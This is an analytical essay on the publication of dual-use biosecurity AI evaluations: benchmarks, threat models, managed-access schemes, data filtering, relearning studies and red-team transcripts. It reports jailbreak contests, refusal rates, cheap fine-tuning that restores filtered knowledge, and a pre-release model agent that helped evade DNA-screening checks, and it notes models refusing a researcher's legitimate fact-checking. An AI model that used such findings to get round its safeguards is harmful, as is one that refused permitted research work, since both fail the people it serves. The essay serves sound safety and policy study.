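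There was still no working arrangement two months later, when the World Health Organization brought influenza specialists, the two teams and the journals together in Geneva. The participants concluded that partial publication would not work for these papers, because public health agencies needed the results soon and a channel for sharing the withheld details across many countries would take too long to set up. Export controls were a further obstacle, because the US exemption for published research does not cover details shared only with a few chosen foreign scientists.

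The advisory board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts. It voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared within three months. The missing channel was one reason, and participants at the Geneva meeting saw it as a major obstacle. But the board also judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could help countries spot dangerous strains. If a channel had existed, partial publication would have remained possible, but the board might still have preferred to publish everything.

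### Access through a third party

A team led by Microsoft faced a similar choice a decade later and did set up a channel. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. The team found that AI tools could redesign known toxins in ways this software sometimes missed, and helped the companies improve the software before announcing the problem. When Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues submitted the work to *Science*, they withheld some sensitive details, and the reviewers asked for them.

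Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, which was to hand the details to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want them must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can release the material more widely if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. *Science* published the paper on these terms in October 2025, and Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

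In Microsoft Research's podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explains that the restricted material has three parts: the redesigned sequences, the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the computer code. The project team thought the sequences might make an attacker's life a bit easier, and that adding the screening results might make it "quite a bit easier". The combination is more dangerous because it shows which sequences the software missed, so the team gave it its own tier.

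Alexanian, who also co-wrote the guidance for newcomers with Bakerlee, says the team asked what someone could do with each piece of data and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. As a result, the team published a good deal that it had left out of a December 2024 draft. IBBIS also starts by assuming that most applicants should get access. It gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons and invites them to reply, which most researchers can't expect from a company that refuses to share a benchmark.

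The arrangement took a long time to negotiate. Wittmann recalls in the same podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to put in it. He hopes other teams can now copy the process, though few university groups could afford an endowment. Alexanian described the scheme as a pilot. Both of Microsoft's accounts date from the month of publication, so they describe the scheme's rules but not how many people have applied or succeeded.

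A secrecy agreement also gets weaker as more people sign it. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one leaks it is 63%. Managed access makes sense for material that would do limited damage if it leaked, or that only a few people need. The Forum seems to accept this, since it would keep full threat models for the most severe dangers mostly private even within trusted networks.

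### Grading data by risk

*Science* negotiated its arrangement for a single paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes standing rules for whole types of data. It sorts biological data into five levels according to what an AI model might learn from it. Level 0, which contains the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. The rules would apply only to newly created data. For the most sensitive levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only outputs that passed a check could leave.

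The levels are based on some evidence that training data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left many viral genomes out of its training data, and it performed poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. It improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on such viruses. But the classification assumes that a model learns mainly what its data directly describes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from large volumes of simpler data. The aggregation problem would then return, because many records from a low level could together teach a model what the restrictions on a high level were meant to keep from it.

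Grading also raises the question of how much to restrict. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a version of the proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how this would have worked in that pandemic. The exemption would have helped once officials recognised the outbreak as significant, but in the first days researchers could not have shared data freely until someone made that decision.

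Fairness is another difficulty. A committee that relies on recognising an applicant's university will tend to favour people at famous ones. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development against epidemics, says a key challenge is ensuring that responsible users anywhere in the world can access its planned system of data and AI tools. It recommends setting clear, objective criteria in advance. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from January 2026, likewise calls for transparent criteria that developers apply consistently.

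### Fifty harmless examples

The Forum's advice to print one example question works well for a single report. But if fifty reports follow it, a reader can collect fifty questions, and the Forum makes nobody responsible for assessing them together. Suppose fifty groups of growers each write their own pumpkin test and publish one example, and 45 of the examples are about splitting. A beginner learns more from these examples than from the ninety questions in the original test, because 45 groups have independently reached the same judgement.

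Evaluators will probably choose their mildest questions as examples, so a collection of these examples would give a distorted picture of what they think is important. That reduces the risk, but it also makes the examples much less useful, because untypical questions do little to help readers interpret a score.

Removing sensitive words from the examples can fail in a similar way. Suppose two companies use the same pumpkin test and happen to publish the same question. One prints "Why do Atlantic Giants split after [weather]?" and the other prints "Why do [variety] split after heavy rain?" A reader with both reports can reconstruct the whole question.

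The problem is easy to remedy for shared benchmarks. The owner could choose one example, remove the sensitive words once, and ask every company to print that version. Fifty reports that relied on eight benchmarks would then contain only eight different questions between them. For private benchmarks, someone would have to keep a register of published examples and compare each new one with it. The Forum could do this for its members, and a government institute could do it for everyone.

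Managed access makes accumulation easier to track, because a custodian who handles individual requests can keep the kind of running count that Motro and colleagues proposed for databases. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping tamper-proof records of who used which data and looking for unusual combinations of datasets. But a person could ask IBBIS for one set, SecureBio for another and a university for a third, and none of them would see anything odd. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest how institutions could train a shared warning system without pooling their raw data, but they note that this would require compatible computer systems, common policies and a lot of trust.

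### What silence gives away

Restaurants in Wales have to display their hygiene ratings. Where display is voluntary, diners have reason to be suspicious of a restaurant that doesn't show its rating. If evaluators publish only reassuring results, readers have the same reason to be suspicious when a result is missing.

How much they learn depends on how often evaluators stay silent for other reasons. Suppose a proportion *q* of results are alarming and evaluators withhold all of these. They also withhold a proportion *s* of the reassuring results, perhaps because nobody had time to write them up. The probability that a missing result is alarming is then

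*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *s*).

If one result in ten is alarming and evaluators withhold only the alarming ones, readers can be certain that any withheld result is alarming. If evaluators also withhold a fifth of the reassuring results, the probability that a withheld result is alarming falls to 36%, still well above the original 10%. Readers learn nothing from the withholding only if evaluators withhold every result.

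Under the Forum's scheme, researchers would normally still publish an overall level of risk, so they wouldn't be completely silent. But leaving out only some results can reveal more than publishing nothing, because the gap may show where the danger is. If a report gives detailed scores for eight areas of biology and only a vague sentence about the ninth, readers know where to look, much as they might have when a project disappeared from the Defense Department's bulletins.

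Evaluators could prevent this by fixing a disclosure rule before they run the test. Medical journals introduced a related safeguard in 2005, when they began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, partly so that researchers could not hide disappointing trials. Before they start, the pumpkin growers could give the show's secretary a page saying, for example, that they will publish the chatbot's overall score to the nearest ten points, print an example question they have already chosen, and never publish scores by topic. Readers would then learn nothing from the absence of a score for splitting. A reporting standard such as STREAM could supply the list of items for the rule to cover.

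A rule of this kind can be compatible with the proposal to publish more when a model lacks an ability, provided the level of risk is public anyway. If evaluators give full details after a reassuring result and few after an alarming one, the lack of detail reveals the result, but readers already know it from the risk rating. Evaluators could announce in advance that a "low" rating always comes with full details and a "high" rating with an outline. They could also apply the rating to the report as a whole, so that gaps don't point to particular topics.

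The drawback is that evaluators must always publish the rating, even the first time a model reaches a new and frightening level. Shevlane and colleagues worried about this kind of announcement. The rule could delay every rating by the same period, say three months, but regulators and other developers would need to know sooner. Evaluators would also need an exception for unforeseen discoveries, but using it would reveal that they had made one. An outside panel could decide on exceptions and publish a yearly total across all evaluators, which would show how often the exception is used without revealing who used it.

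### The Bacterial Biothreat Schema

Threat models are a hard case for any tiered scheme, because evaluators need to discuss them and attackers could use them. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe a threat model that they published in part in December 2025. Their Bacterial Biothreat Schema divides a hypothetical attack into nine categories and 27 smaller elements. Specialists then identified 117 tasks under these headings. A group of specialists and non-specialists wrote questions that an attacker might ask about the tasks, and 1,361 questions remained after editing.

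Grouping questions by task lets evaluators measure the effect of combining answers. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a benchmark of unconnected questions can underestimate the danger of a model that does badly overall but answers every question about one task. A chatbot that gets only 25 out of 100 baking questions right can still teach someone to make sourdough if those 25 cover the whole process. To notice this, an evaluator has to know which questions belong together. But the same grouping that improves the test also makes the collection much more useful to an attacker than a shuffled list.

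Ackerman and colleagues published the names of all nine categories, the outline of five of them, and samples of the tasks and questions. They restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users, because it might serve as a step-by-step "blueprint". After an information-hazard review, they also withheld the details of the remaining four categories, which contain 11 of the 27 elements. People with an established record of AI safety work can request the full schema.

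The review seems to have led to more caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Ackerman and colleagues say that the categories and elements are too general to add anything substantive to the published literature, and the decision to withhold four categories was more cautious than that. But the body of the paper still includes a few examples from the withheld categories, along with the number of elements, tasks and questions in every category. The examples may well be harmless, and the reviewers may have considered them, but they show that reviewing an appendix is not enough if tables and examples elsewhere describe the same material.

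The result is close to the Forum's recommendation to share "fully specified" threat models only within trusted networks. The Forum does not say how much detail makes a threat model fully specified, so Ackerman and colleagues had to decide for themselves. They published the headings and withheld the ordered steps, which is sensible because the order can be valuable even when every step is familiar. Their test for recipients, a record of AI safety work, is less convincing because it shows that someone has a reason to want the schema, but not that they can store it securely.

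Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) went further than the Forum in a later paper in the series, which reports a trial of 1,010 test prompts based on the schema. They did not name the open-source model they tested, because it refused only about 8% of the prompts and they thought publicising this could be hazardous. The Forum would normally name a model that anyone can already obtain, so that outsiders can help to fix the problem. That reason is weaker for a downloadable model, because a fix won't reach the copies people already have. Leaving out the name also allowed the team to publish detailed scores without revealing which model had the weaknesses. But the team judged the model's overall risk to be relatively low, and nobody can check that without knowing which model it was.

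The prompts have no answer key, and the team argues that this minimises the information hazard. It does remove one danger, since a reader can't use the prompts to look up or correct facts. But the team chose prompts that people could not easily answer with an ordinary web search, so anyone who obtained the full set would have a list of questions that are hard to answer by searching and where an AI model might help most.

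## Whether published material adds to what people and AI models can already do

An AI model might answer an expert's question that a web search may not. One side of the publication dispute therefore argues that a published set adds little once a capable model can answer its questions, because anyone can ask the model. The other side replies that companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that some developers keep dangerous subjects out of the training data. If so, a published set could give people, or the models themselves, the knowledge that those safeguards withhold.

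Both sides can be right because they have different readers in mind. The uplift from a set of items S, written V(S|B), depends on the reader's background B, which is much larger for someone with a capable model that will answer their questions. Uplift also differs between parts of the set. If a model already gives the right answers, the answer key is redundant, but the questions may still add something because someone has to think of them.

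Nobody appears to have published a study that measures how much a released evaluation set adds to what people or AI models can already do. Researchers have measured how much AI models help beginners, how models' scores compare with experts', and how much data it takes to restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a model. These results are only indirect evidence in the dispute.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

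The best evidence about people comes from a trial that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the web. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus in a laboratory.

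The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Other results were more favourable to the models. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have lowered people's chances of success by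 about a quarter or more than doubled them.

Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes that there was probably no large effect. The trial was much worse at detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

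The models in the trial had high test scores. One of the trial's researchers recalls, in an essay published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet beginners with these models were no more likely to finish than beginners without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work was also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

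This suggests that answers alone are not enough, which supports the case for publishing. A person who could question a leading model for eight weeks had a much more flexible source than a printed answer key. But the same explanation also supports the case against publishing, because a benchmark contains the technical questions that beginners didn't know how to ask. A published set might have helped the AI group get more useful answers from their models.

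The trial can't settle this, because Hong and colleagues didn't give either group a benchmark. Both groups could also search the open web, where WMDP had been available for over a year, so any effect it had would not have shown up as a difference between them. A trial of a benchmark would have to be large. If 6.6% of people finish without the benchmark, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%.

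Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on several biology benchmarks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate, and on some tests they beat experts. A published answer key would presumably raise scores on the same questions even more, since people could copy from it. Neither kind of improvement would show that anyone could do the laboratory work.

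### Wrong advice and wrong choices

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. Its findings challenge the conclusion that hands-on skill was the obstacle and that no written source would have made much difference.

In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were counted as requesting the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made the laboratory work look very hard. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four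 used the right materials with the wrong method.

Only 29 people could therefore have succeeded. The 12 successes are 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been about half the obstacle it first appeared to be. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, since those who chose the wrong materials might also have failed in the laboratory. People who choose materials carefully may well be more careful in the laboratory too.

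The reanalysis suggests that written information is more valuable than the trial's main result implied. Skill can't make up for choosing the wrong materials, but a reliable answer key could have corrected that choice. Participants could consult AI models, but the advice was often wrong and they often couldn't tell. An answer key checked by experts might therefore have given a reader in mid-2025 something that the best models did not.

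That advantage has probably shrunk. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models also did much worse with badly written prompts. A list of precise questions is useful when a model needs precision to answer well, so it is less useful if newer models can also give good answers to a beginner's confused questions.

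The counts show that the value of a published answer depends on the kind of step it concerns. An answer could correct a wrong choice from a list, but it can't supply manual skill. The counts explain failures within one group on one task, and they don't measure how much better the AI group would have done with newer models, let alone with a benchmark.

### Scores against experts

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's leading model, released in November 2026. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with 21.6% for experts. It scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to pass with test-taking tricks. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens with potential as weapons, SecureBio reports that the model far exceeded the median expert and did modestly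 better than its predecessor, but the public summary gives no exact score.

Judging by these scores, an answer key would add less for someone using the model than for an expert working alone. On 100 virology questions, an average expert gets about 22 right and the model about 61, so the key would supply about 78 answers that the expert lacked and about 39 that the model lacked. Because the user can't tell which of the model's answers are right, the key would also help by identifying them.

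Correct answers are not the same as uplift, as the laboratory trial showed. The scores are also based on expert-written questions, and don't measure whether a beginner would have thought to ask them or could have understood the answers.

They also leave out refusals, because SecureBio counts only the questions that a model answers. The 61% comes from a version with some safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure what a model knows, but not what the public can get from it. In an earlier round of tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the pathogen test and a molecular biology test. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right, its corrected score is 70%, but its user gets correct answers to only seven of the 100 questions.

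A single score also hides differences between questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one leading model from another, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real-world risk. When every leading model gets a question right, publishing the answer adds little for anyone whose model will respond. But evaluators also have little use for such a question, because they need questions that separate good models from better ones. Publishing the answers to those harder questions still gives many readers information that their model would get wrong.

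### Two ways a model could use the material

A person might also use published material to improve a model. This could work in two ways, which require different amounts of data.

One way a developer can use the questions and answers is to train a model further on them, much as a student reads past exam papers. The model may learn the facts in those answers, and perhaps some related knowledge.

The other is to use the answer key to score attempts. Suppose a gardening company trains 20 versions of a chatbot on different books and wants to keep the best. If it has a 100-question test and the key, a computer can mark all 2,000 answers in moments. Otherwise, an expert would have to mark them. A developer can also reward a model during training whenever its answer matches the key. In either case, the model learns from other material or from its own attempts, and the key only shows which attempts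 were better.

An answer key can be enough to score a model on biology questions but contain far too little information to teach it biology. The complete key for the 1,273 four-option biology questions in the WMDP benchmark contains 2,546 bits, about as much as 320 characters of plain text.

But a weak test scores models poorly for attackers as well as for researchers. A developer who rewarded a model for its WMDP score might only teach it to prefer long answers, since those are often the right ones. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to restore, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions, since false statements can't teach correct facts.

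Someone with a strong model may not need a published answer key, because the model can grade the answers. A key adds most on questions that no available model answers reliably.

### Restoring knowledge that a developer left out

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the main test of whether later training can restore missing knowledge to a language model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. On the 868 WMDP questions that are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones scored 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

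O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's publishers share only on request. They went through the collection twice, a total of 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

How reassuring that is depends on the cost of the extra training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that number as roughly what is needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would now cost less than $100. The contract for training the original models was worth $476,000. But the $100 estimate assumes that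 someone already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle, because assembling it could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars.

If they are right, publishing a well-chosen collection removes the most laborious part of the work. For this purpose, though, the valuable part of WMDP is its restricted collection of papers, not the public questions.

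A model can also use a document without further training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. But the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the passage, so that person wouldn't need the model. They make the same point about search tools, which a person could use directly. A model adds more when there are thousands of passages that nobody has time to read.

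The evidence on biological models is more mixed. Evo 2 is trained on DNA instead of English, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained one version of it further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people and, for comparison, another on viruses that infect bacteria. They withheld some details of the method as an information hazard.

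The small collection restored a little of the model's lost ability. On 12 human viruses that neither version had seen, the version trained on the collection predicted the genetic sequence slightly better than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also somewhat better at recognising mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on that task, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, while the original did no better than guessing and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

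Black and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of the missing ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison possible by training pairs of protein models at five sizes, one model in each pair with viral proteins and one without. Further training on the missing proteins brought the filtered models almost level with their unfiltered counterparts. The computing for this further training cost under $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

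However, the models needed data from the same virus families that the filter had removed, and they didn't generalize easily from one family to another. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for controls on data, although most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the data needed for such retraining were well controlled, people would have less reason to worry about releasing models openly.

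According to *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from CITP, a Princeton research centre, harmful knowledge can persist in a biological model's inner layers after data filtering, and common techniques can recover it. A published collection adds less to a model that has kept such knowledge.

### Why size does not settle it

A benchmark is tiny next to most of the collections in these experiments.

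| Material | Approximate size | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's public biology questions | 1,273 questions, or about 130,000 tokens at 100 tokens each | These studies did not test it |
| WMDP's restricted biology papers | 24,453 papers, or 305 million tokens over two readings | Filtered language models resisted for a long time, but recovery would cost under $100 |
| Human virus genomes | 110 genomes | Evo 2 recovered a little |
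| Viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens | Protein models recovered almost fully |
| General multiple-choice questions, without dual-use biology | 98,764 documents, or 36 million tokens | WMDP scores rose by about two percentage points |

The restricted papers contain about 1,200 times as many tokens as the public questions. In the last row, O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model extensive practice on multiple-choice tests, and it still lacked most of the knowledge. A set of 1,273 questions is therefore unlikely to teach a model a whole subject it has never encountered.

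But the number of items can be misleading. Black and colleagues used only 110 genomes, fewer than a tenth of the number of questions in WMDP, but a genome is much longer than a question and is the kind of data Evo 2 learns from. An English-language quiz about viruses would be useless for the same purpose, however long it was.

The amount of training data needed also depends on what the model already knows. Many safeguards suppress knowledge without removing it, and O'Brien and colleagues report that dozens or hundreds of training examples have been enough to undo such safeguards. A benchmark can easily contain that many. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that ordinary further training on text unrelated to biology could weaken such a safeguard, so someone who wanted to restore suppressed knowledge would not necessarily need a hazardous benchmark.

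So published questions seem to add little as learning material. If the knowledge is missing, there are too few questions to supply it, and if it is only suppressed, harmless text may restore it just as well. This argument is weaker for a narrow subject, where a few hundred answers might cover most of what matters. It doesn't apply to an answer key used for scoring, which can be useful even if it is only 320 characters long.

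### AI as a compiler

AI models now do much of the clerical work of compiling public facts, so a published collection saves less effort than it used to, at least for anyone with a model that doesn't refuse the task. This strengthens Quist's case against withholding what a clerk could compile.

In the pumpkin library, the list of 40 useful papers cut a beginner's work from about 61 hours to ten. Suppose a model now searches the library and suggests 60 papers, including 36 of the useful ones. Reading all 60 takes 15 hours, so the list saves only five hours and adds the four papers that the model missed. If the model refuses to discuss pumpkins, the list still saves about 51 hours.

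The example assumes that models can do the expert's job of recognising what matters, but there is little evidence on whether they can. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a trial in which two leading experts on pandemics questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new threats. OpenAI did not publish the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

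The same model correctly answers most of the virology questions that experts get wrong. It seems to be much better at answering questions than at working out which unexplored ones are worth asking. If so, published answers will stop adding anything new before the experts' choice of questions does. But most benchmarks depend on judging which topics in an established field are important, which is easier than inventing a new threat. A model could make that judgement well even if it failed to invent new threats.

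Published material adds more when AI models refuse harmful requests, but how much more is uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across all the subjects tested. Determined people can get around such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did well on dual-use biology questions despite the models' safeguards, and anyone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model can often remove its refusals. A published set therefore adds most for people who have no model that will answer harmful requests and lack the skill to make one do so.

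How much published material adds can also change quickly. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, refused only 2% of requests on one of SecureBio's high-risk tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. If a publisher released a hazardous set because models already answered its questions, the models could stop answering them a few weeks later, and the set would then be one of the easier places to find the answers.

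Models also refuse honest users. When Turner was fact-checking a review of biosecurity benchmarks, nearly every model he tried refused to help, and he eventually finished the work by hand. Such refusals make a published collection more useful to researchers in his position, as well as to attackers.

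## Whether red-team transcripts become safe to publish once the flaw is fixed

Unlike a benchmark question, which stays the same whichever model answers it, a red-team transcript records how one version of one model behaved, and the developer may change that model the following week. One possible compromise is to keep a transcript private while the weakness exists and publish it after the repair. Software researchers have treated security flaws in roughly this way for decades.

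### The route and the answer

Suppose a magicians' society has a chatbot that coaches beginners but must not explain the members' secret tricks. A tester fails nineteen times to get a trick out of it, but on the twentieth attempt the chatbot explains how the trick of sawing someone in half is done. The transcript now contains the failed attempts, the successful one and the chatbot's answer, none of which would appear in a benchmark.

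The society then repairs the chatbot so that the twentieth approach fails too. Printing the route now does little harm, at least with this chatbot. But anyone who reads the transcript still learns the trick without needing the chatbot.

A working attack can be useful to others because such attacks are hard to find. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break models' safeguards. About one in 36 attempts succeeded, and only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all. Failed attempts are less useful, but knowing about them saves the next person from repeating them, and some might work on a different model.

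Let *R* be the expected harm from publishing the route before any repair, and *C* the expected harm from publishing the answer. If the repair works on a proportion *f* of the models that an attacker might use, the harm that remains is roughly

(1 − *f*) · *R* + *C*.

Even a perfect repair, with *f* = 1, leaves *C* unchanged. *C* is often close to zero, since a reader learns nothing dangerous from, for example, a chatbot's insults. *C* matters more when experts question a capable model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model's answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information when OpenAI's outer filters were off.

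### The conversations Anthropic released in 2022

Anthropic published 38,961 red-team transcripts in August 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company collected them and why it released them. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Each record also contains the tester's short description of the approach, a rating of its success from 0 to 4, and an automatic score for how harmful the replies were. A reader can therefore sort the file to find the attacks that worked. The testers considered about 35% of their attempts successful.

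The main reason for the release was to let other researchers learn from the failures and use the data to build safeguards, such as filters that recognise harmful text. Few groups could afford to collect their own data, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. An earlier public set of about 5,000 conversations also provided a precedent, and researchers seemed to find it useful.

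Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use, and that critics could quote the worst replies to give the company bad press. They reviewed a sample of the transcripts and removed personal information with an automatic filter, which they expected to make mistakes. They also consulted academics and people at three other companies, who generally favoured release. Even so, the researchers wrote that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

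Some testers asked for instructions that only a specialist could judge, and Ganguli and colleagues also didn't know whether those testers had the expertise to tell if the replies were harmful. This doubt matters more for dangerous subjects. A publisher in that position can't estimate *C*. A wrong answer may be harmless, but only an expert can recognise it as wrong, and an expert's note confirming a right answer would make that answer more dangerous.

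The release is therefore a weak precedent for publishing what experts get out of a current model. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts, the most common subjects included discrimination, offensive language and bullying, and readers rarely learn anything from answers on those subjects. Ganguli and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable.

### What redacted transcripts reveal together

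Anthropic's researchers also plotted all the conversations on a map, with similar ones close together and successful attacks in brighter colours. Anthropic explains in a memo about the research that this helped them see where the models were most vulnerable. For example, testers judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy, a difference no single transcript could have shown.

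Removing the text from the transcripts doesn't prevent this. Suppose the magicians' chatbot gives away a secret in 5% of conversations about card tricks and 30% of conversations about coin tricks, and the society publishes only the subject and outcome of each conversation. With one conversation on each subject, there is about a two-in-three chance that both would fail, so a reader would learn very little. With 100 on each, the reader would see about five successes for cards and 30 for coins, and would know to ask about coins.

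The society could leave out the outcomes, but readers may still be able to infer them. If an editor blacks out only the harmful answers, the black rectangles mark the successes. Even if the editor blacks out everything, the short transcripts are likely to be the successful ones when testers stop as soon as they succeed. Hiding the subjects as well would solve the problem but leave researchers almost nothing to study.

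Published totals can have the same effect without any transcripts. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private but reports how often attacks get past each model's chemical and biological safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates are 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological. The difference gives an attacker a reason to start with biology and OpenAI a reason to improve those safeguards, though it doesn't prove that they are weaker, since the attacks in the biological benchmark may be harder to resist.

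Red-team transcripts are also a less reliable guide to a model's weaknesses if the labels showing which attacks succeeded are wrong. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge the same transcripts, the reviewers and the original tester often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. On a yes-or-no judgement, their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

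### A repair before release

When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, OpenAI repaired a weakness before the public could use the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later.

The most important finding was that the early version, acting as an AI agent with its outer filters off, refused 2% of requests to help someone evade the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. On 6 November OpenAI supplied the updated versions, including the one that refused every request without outer filters. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December.

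In versions with the full set of safeguards, the outer filters blocked every request. SecureBio still considered the weakness important, since someone might get past those filters or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer.

The repair took a week, and the public learned of the weakness 33 days after OpenAI did. Conditions for publication were nearly ideal because one company controlled the model, it had never released the faulty version, and the people who found the weakness could test the repair. Even so, SecureBio's summary describes the problem only in general terms and reports refusal rates.

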